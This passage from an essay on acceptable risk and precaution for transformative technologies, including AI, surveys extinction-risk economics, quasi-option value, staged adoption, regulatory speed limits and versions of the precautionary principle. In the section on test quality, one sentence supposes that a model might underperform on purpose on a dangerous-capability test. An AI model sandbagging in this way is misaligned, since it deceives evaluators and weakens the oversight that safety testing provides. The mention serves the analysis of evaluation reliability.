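| 2 | About 0.001% |

At 0.7, the gains from growth add up to infinity, so any chance of survival is enough to justify the gamble. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 more realistic and conclude that society should tolerate very little risk. (Their text gives the third result as 0.0028%, but their table and formula give 0.28%.)

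The strict results also depend on an assumption that receives less attention. Growiec and Prettner measure welfare with the function

u(C) = (C¹⁻ᶿ − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ is the coefficient of risk aversion and C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Welfare is zero at subsistence, when C is 1. Their published results imply that C is about 47,000 today, as if a person who spends $47,000 a year could subsist on $1. With θ at 1.5, people would then already enjoy more than 99% of the highest possible welfare, and growth could add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence instead, the same formula would raise the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 6%.

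The model has other implications that many people would reject. With θ at 1.5, even certain extinction is acceptable in the model if it comes at least 196 years after AI takes over, because the discount rate makes welfare that far ahead nearly worthless. A more patient society would often accept a greater risk of immediate extinction because it puts more value on the growth that follows if the gamble succeeds. Growiec and Prettner warn that the usual estimates of risk aversion come from individuals and may not describe how humanity should treat a risk to its survival.

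Even their 0.28% is far looser than the limits on an F/N diagram. A one-off 0.28% chance of killing 8 billion people means about 22 million expected deaths, while the gentler line allows an average of one death per century from events of that size. The gap exists because the economic models allow growth to compensate for the chance of extinction, while the F/N line, once drawn, makes no further allowance for benefits. Better estimates of the risk would not close it. A higher growth rate will not persuade people who reject trading a chance of extinction for growth.

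### Who has standing to set the limit

In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where companies mostly govern themselves. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, but also want companies to start experimenting with their own. In a survey of experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

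Leaving the choice to companies could greatly change the limit. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will decide for everyone, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble or may feel that competition forces them to. They infer this willingness from the leaders' public statements and careers, which is weak evidence. But if leaders are more willing to gamble, the effect could be large. In Growiec and Prettner's table, a leader with a coefficient of 1 would accept a 45% chance of extinction on behalf of a public that, with a coefficient of 1.5, would accept 0.28%.

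Regulators have a better claim to decide how much risk is tolerable because they answer to elected governments and can consult the public, as American nuclear regulators did when they set their safety goals. But AI regulators still depend on companies for much of the information about what models can do.

A national government also has no clear right to accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford to repair may be catastrophic for a poorer one. The international agency for nuclear power leaves specific risk thresholds to national authorities, which is why France's limit for core damage can be ten times stricter than the American one. If AI were regulated the same way, the country with the loosest limit could expose everyone else to a risk of extinction that their own governments had refused to accept.

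## When to wait before an irreversible step

Even when a risk is tolerable, it may be better to wait before taking it. People can reverse some steps if bad news arrives, but taking an irreversible step now gives up the chance to use what they learn later in deciding whether to take it. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves it out.

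The argument for waiting goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are not averse to risk. The average doesn't account for a planner's ability to wait and build the road only if the forest turns out to matter little.

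### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods if it is benign. If it is harmful, deploying it in either period causes a permanent loss of 150. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, and a perfect test will be ready after one period.

| Choice | Benign (90%) | Harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now | 20 | −150 | 3 |
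| Wait one period, then deploy without a test | 10 | −150 | −6 |
| Wait one period for a perfect test | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Waiting for the test is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3. Waiting gives up an average of 9 in benefits but avoids an average loss of 15, for a net gain of 6. An analyst who compares deploying now only with never deploying will recommend deploying now, because 3 is better than 0.

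Deploying now can be better than waiting, even when the step is irreversible. If the chance of harm were below 6.25%, the benefits lost by waiting would outweigh the losses avoided, even with a perfect test on the way. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversibility always favours waiting. Arrow and Fisher subtracted quasi-option value from the value of the irreversible project, and a good enough project would still be worth doing after that subtraction.

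The result also depends on the loss being permanent. If people could withdraw the technology after a first loss of 5, deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5, nearly twice as much as waiting for the perfect test. Deploying now would be better than waiting as long as the first loss stayed below 90. Making a technology easier to withdraw can therefore be worth more than testing it better.

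### How good the test has to be

Few tests are perfect. If the test catches only a share *d* of harmful cases and never gives a false alarm, waiting is worth

9 − 15(1 − d)

This beats deploying now only if *d* is above 60%. If *d* is below 40%, the formula gives a negative number, so a pass is too weak to act on and the decision-maker should leave the technology alone.

For AI, a small change in a test can determine whether waiting is justified. If a model succeeds at the simulated network attack 10% of the time, a ten-attempt test has a 65% chance of detecting this ability, which is just enough to justify waiting. With eight attempts, the chance is 57%, which is too low. A model that has the ability being tested but performs badly on purpose would lower *d* further.

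False alarms do less damage in this example. If a test caught every harmful technology, waiting would be no worse than deploying now even if the test also rejected up to two thirds of benign ones.

Larger losses make the requirement much stricter, and for a catastrophe, waiting helps only if the evidence it produces is extremely good. If the loss were 1,500, deploying now would be worth −132, so the choice would be between waiting for the test and giving up the technology. Relying on the test would be worthwhile only if it caught more than 94% of harmful cases. At a loss of 150,000, it would have to catch more than 99.94%, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the harm would be too high.

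### Two kinds of option value

A second version of the idea comes from finance, where an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this to investment in 1994. A company that can build a factory next year holds something like an option, and building now uses it up.

Some economists took the two versions to be the same, until Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that they differ. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the difference:

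- Quasi-option value is what learning adds if the decision-maker waits. In the example, waiting is worth 9 with the test. Without the test, the decision-maker would drop the technology and get 0, so the quasi-option value is 9.
- Dixit and Pindyck's value is what the decision-maker gains from being able to postpone the choice. The best result with that freedom is 9 and the best now-or-never result is 3, so the value is 6.

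Each has its own decision rule. Under the first, the decision-maker should deploy now only if the project's ordinary net value, 3, is greater than the quasi-option value plus the value of deploying later without new information (zero here). Under the second, the decision-maker should wait whenever the value is above zero.

Mixing the rules leads to mistakes. Suppose the test catches 73% of harmful cases, which makes waiting worth about 5. The quasi-option value is then 5, and Dixit and Pindyck's value is 5 minus the project's net value of 3, or 2. An analyst who subtracted that 2 from the net value of 3 would get 1 and deploy, although waiting is better.

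### When only use reveals the harm

So far, we have assumed that the test result arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why this is often untrue. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time its effects are clear, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma.

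If people can learn nothing without deploying, the result of the example reverses. Waiting is then worth 0, and deploying now, which is worth 3, is the best choice.

Fisher and Hanemann separate "independent learning", which happens without the project, from "dependent learning", which requires it. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common when the uncertainty concerns environmental damage. Waiting still gains nothing unless someone does the research, and they point out that somebody has to pay for it.

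Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies the distinction to AI. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of full adoption in the first period. Suppose adoption brings benefits of 10 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 30 per period. For a single period, adoption pays on average only if the chance of harm is below one third. But if full adoption reveals the harm and people can then reverse it, adopting pays up to a 50% chance of harm, ignoring discounting. (The draft prints the general formula with a wrong sign. The 50% follows from its payoff equation.)

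Gans then compares two ways of learning with a case in which nobody learns. "Optimistic" here means adoption looks worthwhile given current beliefs.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

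The bottom right cell contains the original argument for waiting. The top row shows why critics of a pause can accept the logic of quasi-option value and still want faster adoption.

The row that applies depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they do for building materials. Gans thinks they work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Researchers may find in a laboratory that a new social media algorithm is harmless in the short term but miss its wider effects on behaviour.

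Gans mainly considers harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, where early damage is visible and limited. When a catastrophe isn't preceded by smaller harms, learning by using the technology may mean learning from the catastrophe itself. The case for faster adoption is therefore weakest for these risks, where early evidence is most needed.

### Safeguards and the limits of caution

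The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, points out that policy costs can be as irreversible as environmental damage. If a government builds special equipment and the danger turns out to be small, it cannot recover the money. The reason for waiting before an irreversible step then also applies to building the safeguard.

Suppose a technology is already in use, with the same 10% chance of a loss of 150, and a safeguard that costs 12 would prevent the loss. Buying the safeguard now is worthwhile because it avoids an average loss of 15. But if a perfect test is coming, the government could wait and buy the safeguard only if the test shows it is needed. Even if the damage occurred before the test result in one in ten harmful cases, waiting would cost an average of only 2.6. If the loss were 1,500 instead, waiting would cost an average of about 16, and the government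 should buy the safeguard now. The larger the possible catastrophe, the more likely it is that irreversible harm is a greater concern than wasted spending.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that more uncertainty calls for more caution only under certain conditions. In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on the total amount consumed. Scientists will report on the toxicity later, and people must decide whether to consume less now because a report is coming.

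Two effects pull in opposite directions. People can cut back later if the report is bad, which is a reason to make fewer sacrifices now. But people who expect good information will also take bigger risks later when the news is good, so their future becomes more variable, which is a reason to be careful now. Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect wins only if

prudence > 2 × absolute risk aversion

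Prudence measures how much more people save when their future income becomes riskier. Absolute risk aversion measures how strongly they dislike a gamble of a fixed size. In the simplest standard case, the condition holds only if the coefficient of risk aversion is below 1. Growiec and Prettner considered values above 1 more realistic. At those values, the prospect of better science justifies consuming more of the suspect good today.

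Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the condition is sufficient for more caution but not necessary. They conclude that the argument for keeping options open holds widely and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* supports this conclusion except when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

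The dispute is about how much of something to do, such as how quickly to let a technology spread. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result still holds for all-or-nothing choices like the two-period example. All of these models require probabilities, unlike the precautionary rules that people use when they have none.

### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may cause a disaster. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with the technology's power.

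Society learns simply from time passing without a disaster. If *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, then each quiet year lowers *μ* at the rate

λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In their example, *μ* starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. Sectors with little to lose therefore switch first, and adoption typically speeds up as confidence grows.

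Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%, assuming that a disaster would cause damage of one to five times a sector's output and leave half of the sectors unable to stop using the technology. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the possible damage grows faster too, and because a few years' delay matters less when the long-run benefits are so large. This holds only for large damages. In sectors where the benefits would exceed the damage even after a disaster, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

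The 40- and 60-year figures are not forecasts for AI. They depend heavily on how slowly society learns. If a disaster would become apparent after two years on average instead of 20, the same formulas give full adoption in about 12 and 13 years.

A more serious problem is that the model treats years without a disaster as evidence of safety. It assumes that a more powerful technology makes a disaster worse but no more likely. That assumption fails if new capabilities can push a system past a tipping threshold, in which case years without a disaster under weaker technology are little evidence that stronger technology is safe. The model also assumes that society learns equally fast whether one sector adopts the technology or all of them do, which Gans disputes.

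Companies left to themselves would adopt a new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, in high-risk sectors before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely while banning the technology in high-risk ones until a set date. This requires the regulator to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

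### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The company learns from larger scale and from the passage of time, and it may know more than the regulator. It also wants to scale up more than society would, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

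Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can use a simple rule, which they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own information. It caps the company at that level, lets it go slower, and revises the cap as new information arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however eager it is within the model's assumptions.

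Under the cap, society gets at least the value of the regulator's plan. If the company goes up to the cap every time, society gets exactly that plan. The company stops short only if it has seen bad news or a good reason to wait. Since it is keener on the technology than society is, anything that makes it hold back is an even better reason for society to want it to.

Some other rules, including certain taxes, offer the same guarantee. But Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of levels, only the speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will never reach a point where it would do better by abandoning the rule. Time-consistency matters because a company that expects the regulator to give way may scale up, or stop, to influence the next rule.

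The guarantee depends on how good the regulator's plan is. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, the cap will be too high, and a company with no better information will go right up to it. The model also leaves out rivals that do not wait and companies that are more cautious than society, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. The proof assumes that the company cannot break the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set limits, who should set them and how to enforce them. They add that the result still holds if slowing down also allows time for safety research.

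Looking back, they consider the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a lot. The learning from scaling is a strong argument, but the lack of significant harm so far is a weaker one if a tipping threshold may lie ahead.

### Pilots as a third choice

A limited pilot may provide some of the knowledge gained from deployment without the full commitment. Collingridge favoured a similar remedy of small, flexible steps that people could learn from quickly and that limited the harm from mistakes.

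*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, finds that a pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone does not justify one. Rapid progress can strengthen the case for a pilot and weaken the case for full deployment, because a company that commits today may be stuck with a system that cannot use later improvements. The model covers the company's own finances and assumes that it can abandon a pilot and lose only what it spent.

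For a dangerous technology, that assumption matters most. Take the two-period example again, but suppose that people learn nothing by waiting. They run a pilot at 5% of full scale, which reveals any harm with certainty and causes 5% of the damage. The pilot is worth

0.9 × (0.5 + 10) − 0.1 × 7.5 = 8.7

That is almost as good as a free perfect test, and much better than deploying now. But the pilot's value falls quickly as the chance rises that a harmful pilot will escape control and cause the full loss of 150. At a 40% chance of escape, the pilot is no better than deploying now. If the full loss is 1,500, the pilot is worth running only if the chance of escape is below about 1.4%.

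A pilot may also be too small to reveal harm. Under Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering harm equals the scale of use, a 5% pilot would miss it 95% of the time. The best first step in the example would then be 80% of full scale, which is too large to be called a pilot. It would be worth 3.6, barely more than deploying everything at once. Fisher and Hanemann noted that the right amount of early development depends on how quickly further development stops adding information. Some harms also take time to appear at any scale, so a short pilot would miss them.

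Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator that does not know how a company will learn from experiments. A fixed tax on risky research combined with a firm quota on experimentation gives the best worst-case result. The paper compares this to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under limits. The quota limits damage only if damage depends on the amount of experimentation.

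Tewari cites a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every series of steps is a true option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to continue or stop, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision to make later. A pilot can fail on any of these:

- A developer that publishes a model's weights for a trial cannot recall the copies, however few people download them at first.
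- An engineered organism that reproduces outside the test site can cause damage out of all proportion to the size of the trial.
- A school system may come to depend on a trial so much that nobody can end it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

A small trial may reduce the chance of a catastrophe without reducing its size. A collider that runs for a day produces fewer collisions than one that runs for ten years, but if a single collision could destroy the Earth, the loss would be the same. Before a trial begins, assessors therefore need evidence from other sources that it will stay contained.

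## Precautionary rules for use without reliable probabilities

The two-period example assumed a 10% chance that the technology was harmful, and the case for waiting depended on that figure. Experts may be unable to agree on one for a new technology. Decision-makers can use precautionary rules to respond to a serious threat without knowing how likely it is. Most of these rules come from environmental law. In the 1970s, West German lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of damaging the environment, although scientists had not yet proved the damage. The German name for this policy became "the precautionary principle" in English.

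### The Rio and Wingspread versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". They should apply this approach "according to their capabilities", which allows poorer countries to do less.

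In 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, an American conference centre, and agreed on a stricter version of the precautionary principle. SEHN, the environmental group that convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even minor harm, and even when scientists have not fully established "some cause and effect relationships". Whoever proposes an activity must prove that it is safe, and the decision must follow an open, democratic process that considers every alternative, including no action.

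Under the Rio version, a government can't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action, but it can still do nothing if every available measure costs too much. The Wingspread version requires action and doesn't mention cost. It also puts the burden of proof on the person proposing the activity, so the decision goes against them if nobody can prove the activity safe or harmful.

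### Damage, evidence and response

Both versions have the same three parts: a level of possible damage, a level of evidence, and a response that follows when a threat reaches both levels. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this structure a "tripod" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Changing any part makes the rule weaker or stronger.

| Part | Weaker rule | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
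| Damage | Irreversible harm to the whole world | Any harm to health or the environment |
| Evidence | Several studies point to harm | Nobody can rule harm out |
| Response | Regulators may act | A ban until someone proves the activity safe |

One of Steel's example rules bans any activity that might lead to irreversible harm, which would let a regulator ban almost any new technology. Another calls for a substitute only when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm and a feasible substitute exists. Responses between permission to regulate and a ban include keeping an activity well below the level at which harm appears, as with the safety margins that Raman and colleagues want for AI capabilities, and requiring the safest available equipment.

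Critics say that every version of the precautionary principle is either trivial or irrational. In their view, weak versions are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Strong versions are irrational because precautions carry risks too, so the principle forbids the measures it calls for. Defenders mainly try to find a version that avoids both problems.

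### Choosing the best worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted form of it as the core of the precautionary principle. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, means that people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) discusses Gardiner's main example, in which option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. B seems sensible if you know nothing about the odds, but A might be better if you knew that the chance of being shot was 1 in 10 million.

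Gardiner borrowed three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls:

- There are no reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that nobody could accept.

He added that the threat must be realistic. In his view, climate change meets all these conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that regulators cannot care so little about that cost, because much more expensive energy would probably increase poverty and unemployment.

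Steel instead objects that when a precaution is cheap and certain to prevent a catastrophe, most decision rules recommend it, so their agreement is little help in choosing a rule when precaution is expensive. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also rejects Gardiner's proposal, arguing that several practices used in navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his single rule does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

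In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood pay to keep the option of preventing it later, which applies the reasoning about the value of learning. He also recommends special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. Both principles are much looser than maximin. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls that rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off, although he thinks it is attractive in a few situations, including when nobody can assign probabilities.

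Even then, Sunstein wants regulators to ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5 and another could yield 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first, which gives up 5 in the best case to save 1 in the worst. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is a small sum of money. His method doesn't need probabilities, but it does require regulators to judge how much better or worse each outcome is, not just rank them.

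### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that if an action may cause severe harm to the public across the world, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. They reserve this rule for "ruin", meaning total and irreversible loss that spreads through a whole system, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. They class nuclear accidents as comparatively limited and genetically modified crops as a global threat.

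Their first argument is about repetition. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin because it is small has the same reason to take the next one, and if this goes on forever, ruin becomes certain unless the risks shrink fast enough. If each risk were half the size of the one before, for example, even an endless series would carry a total risk below 2 in 10,000. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to limit total risk over time, but a weaker one to ban every action that carries some risk.

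Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. But this calculation cannot rank two dangerous options. A 1 in 10 chance of ruin and a 1 in a billion chance both have an infinite expected loss, although anyone would prefer the smaller chance. Also, the loss is infinite only if humanity would otherwise last forever. If other dangers gave humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, it could expect to last about 10,000 more years, and losing those years would be an enormous but finite loss.

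Taleb and colleagues treat some natural risks as practically zero so that the rule doesn't forbid everything. They reason that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, and add that "otherwise we would not be here". The same fact led Tegmark and Bostrom to discount the Earth's survival as evidence that colliders are safe.

The distinction between local and systemic harm is more useful than the infinities. An analyst can often study how a system is connected and tell whether a failure could spread, even without knowing how likely the failure is. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, risk managers were reassured by decades of stable data while banks were becoming more dependent on one another. Studying those connections could have revealed a danger that didn't show up in the data.

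### Fat-tailed losses

The economist Martin Weitzman showed how extreme outcomes can dominate a decision within ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Most analyses assume a "thin tail", meaning that outcomes become rapidly less likely as they get more extreme. Human weight has a thin tail, since no adult weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has a "fat tail", because a few people are thousands of times richer than average. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that uncertainty about how a system works tends to produce fat tails, because experience provides little evidence about events far outside it.

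The result follows from how people value consumption when they are poor. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. Analysts who want to know the value of saving a dollar for the future therefore add up

p₁ × 4 + p₂ × 4² + p₃ × 4³ + …

where pₙ is the probability that consumption halves *n* times. With a thin enough tail, the probabilities soon fall by much more than three quarters at each step, so the terms shrink and the sum settles. With a fat tail, each further halving eventually becomes almost as likely as the one before, so the terms grow and the sum is infinite. A lower coefficient only delays this, as long as it stays above zero. Taken literally, Weitzman's "dismal theorem" means that people today should give up almost everything to protect the future.

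Weitzman avoided that conclusion by putting a very large but limited value on preventing the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on saving a life. This made the sum finite, but the answer then depends heavily on that value and on how much of the tail the analyst includes. Using 22 climate studies, he roughly estimated a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", but an analysis that stopped at 6°C would omit the cases that matter most.

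Nordhaus (2010) pointed out that Weitzman's dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to their technical form. Those ideas give analysts a good reason to check how much their results depend on the tail of the distribution. But analysts still need probabilities, because they have to judge how fat that tail is.

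### One decision under different rules

In the two-period example without the option of waiting for a test, deploying yields 20 or −150, and holding back yields 0. Deploying has a positive expected value only if the chance of harm is below 20/170, or about 12%. Maximin favours holding back even if the chance of harm is one in a billion, because 0 is better than −150.

Now suppose a rival may deploy a harmful version if the first developer holds back. The rival takes less care, so the result is −160.

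| Choice | Benign | Harmful, rival would hold back | Harmful, rival would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 20 | −150 | −150 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −160 |

Although maximin seemed extremely cautious, it now favours deploying first, because −150 is better than −160. It would do so even if the rival had only a one in a million chance of deploying.

Minimax regret, which also needs no probabilities, still favours holding back. It picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, with regret measured as in the flood-wall example. Deploying could turn out 150 worse than the alternative, while holding back could turn out at most 20 worse. Different writers have based the precautionary principle on each of these rules, and Steel objects that the principle cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

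| Rule | No rival | A rival may deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Hold back if the chance of harm is above 12% | Hold back above 22% if the rival would deploy half the time, or above 77% if it would do so 90% of the time |
| Maximin | Hold back | Deploy |
| Minimax regret | Hold back | Hold back |
| Gardiner's conditions | Hold back if a gain of 20 hardly matters | No answer, since neither option prevents catastrophe |
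| Sunstein's comparison | Hold back unless a gain of 20 is very important | No clear answer, since the worst cases are close |
| Steel's requirements | Hold back, unless a cheaper precaution would do | Hold back only if the evidence of danger from the rival is weaker |
| Argument from ruin | Hold back if the harm would be total and worldwide | Look for an option that avoids ruin, such as an agreement with the rival |

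The rules mostly lead to the same choice unless the precaution itself is dangerous. In that case, the probability that the rival deploys matters a great deal, but neither maximin nor minimax regret uses it.

People may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds, and *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than missing probabilities. If the decision-maker weighted the harmful outcome at twice its probability, the threshold in the case without a rival would fall from about 12% to about 6%. Unlike maximin, this approach allows a small enough risk to be worth taking.

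These comparisons cover only the outcomes in the table. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a weighted "residual" state for all unlisted outcomes, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. Suppose the residual state has a weight of 0.1 and the risky option has a weighted advantage of 18 in the listed states. The safe option is then at least as good overall if it would be at least 180 better in the residual state. Such a number is hard to justify because its plausibility depends on whether one expects most surprises from new technology to be unpleasant.

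### Objections and replies

The objection that precaution forbids every option applies to many choices besides those involving competition between rivals. Banning a genetically modified crop may prevent ecological damage, but it may also deprive poor people of cheap food. A rule that forbids anything that might cause serious harm would forbid both growing the crop and banning it.

Some defenders reply that the precautionary principle should apply only when the evidence of harm meets a minimum standard. Steel answers that the evidence that a precaution would itself cause harm may meet the same standard. Another reply is to consider only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent. On this view, giving a patient antibiotics before surgery counts as a precaution against infection, and the risk of resistant bacteria is ignored. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious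 harm.

Steel's own solution is to require proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also forbid it. Among consistent precautions, efficiency favours the cheaper ones. Suppose there is laboratory evidence that a pesticide causes lasting damage, but only speculation that its substitute does. A rule that forbids anything that might cause harm forbids both, but a rule that requires some scientific evidence forbids only the pesticide, so it can consistently be used to recommend the substitute. If the evidence against both were equally strong and the harms equally serious, no version of this rule would forbid one and allow the other. Steel's requirements prevent the principle from contradicting itself, but sometimes the decision has to be made by some other method.

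Another objection is that the principle can justify any precaution, because it lets even very improbable harms determine the decision. The philosopher Neil Manson illustrated this with an absurd possibility that no one can rule out, that God severely punishes people who form beliefs to avoid future harms instead of following the evidence. The usual reply is that only realistic threats count, and the philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that all scholars who work on the principle seem to agree. But Sunstein points out that calling an outcome unrealistic means assigning it at least a rough probability. Rules for use "without probabilities" therefore still depend on a judgement that the threat's probability is not negligible.

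Addressing even realistic threats can take resources from more urgent ones. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers that have up to a 90% chance of occurring. If it spends everything on the worst cases, it may have nothing left for harms that are very likely.

Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people know the probabilities. Milton Friedman and others thought that people in effect always assign probabilities, which their choices reveal. Sunstein answers that the choices of his two Labradors also reveal probabilities, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the true odds. He concedes that complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can often give at least a range of probabilities. In the example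 without a rival, any range entirely above or below 12% settles the decision.

Critics also complain that precaution ignores lost benefits. This criticism is fair against the Wingspread version, but Rio covers only cost-effective measures, Gardiner restricts his rule to cases where the gains matter little, and Steel prefers cheaper precautions. Taleb and colleagues deliberately leave out benefits because they think nothing can compensate for ruin.

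The proactionary principle gives central weight to the benefits lost when a technology is restricted. The philosopher Max More proposed it as an alternative to the precautionary principle because, he argued, people did not understand the most important past inventions when they first appeared. He wants decision-makers to judge risks by the available science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities lost to restrictions, keep restrictions in proportion to the danger, and protect the freedom to experiment. He also puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology.

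More and the Wingspread group disagree most when evidence is missing. If nobody can estimate the chance of harm in the example, the group would hold back the technology until the developer proves it safe, while More would let the developer go ahead until opponents make a case against it. The two sides are closer when there is good evidence, because Steel, like More, asks for proportionate precautions. More's approach works best when experimenters bear the harm themselves and others can learn from their mistakes, and it is much weaker when an experiment could kill people who never agreed to it. Past inventions, like the Earth's survival, are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because people can only look back on a history they survived.

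### Precaution in arguments about AI

Applying maximin to AI would mean giving up what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He stops well short of supporting a ban, but he thinks it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as one example.

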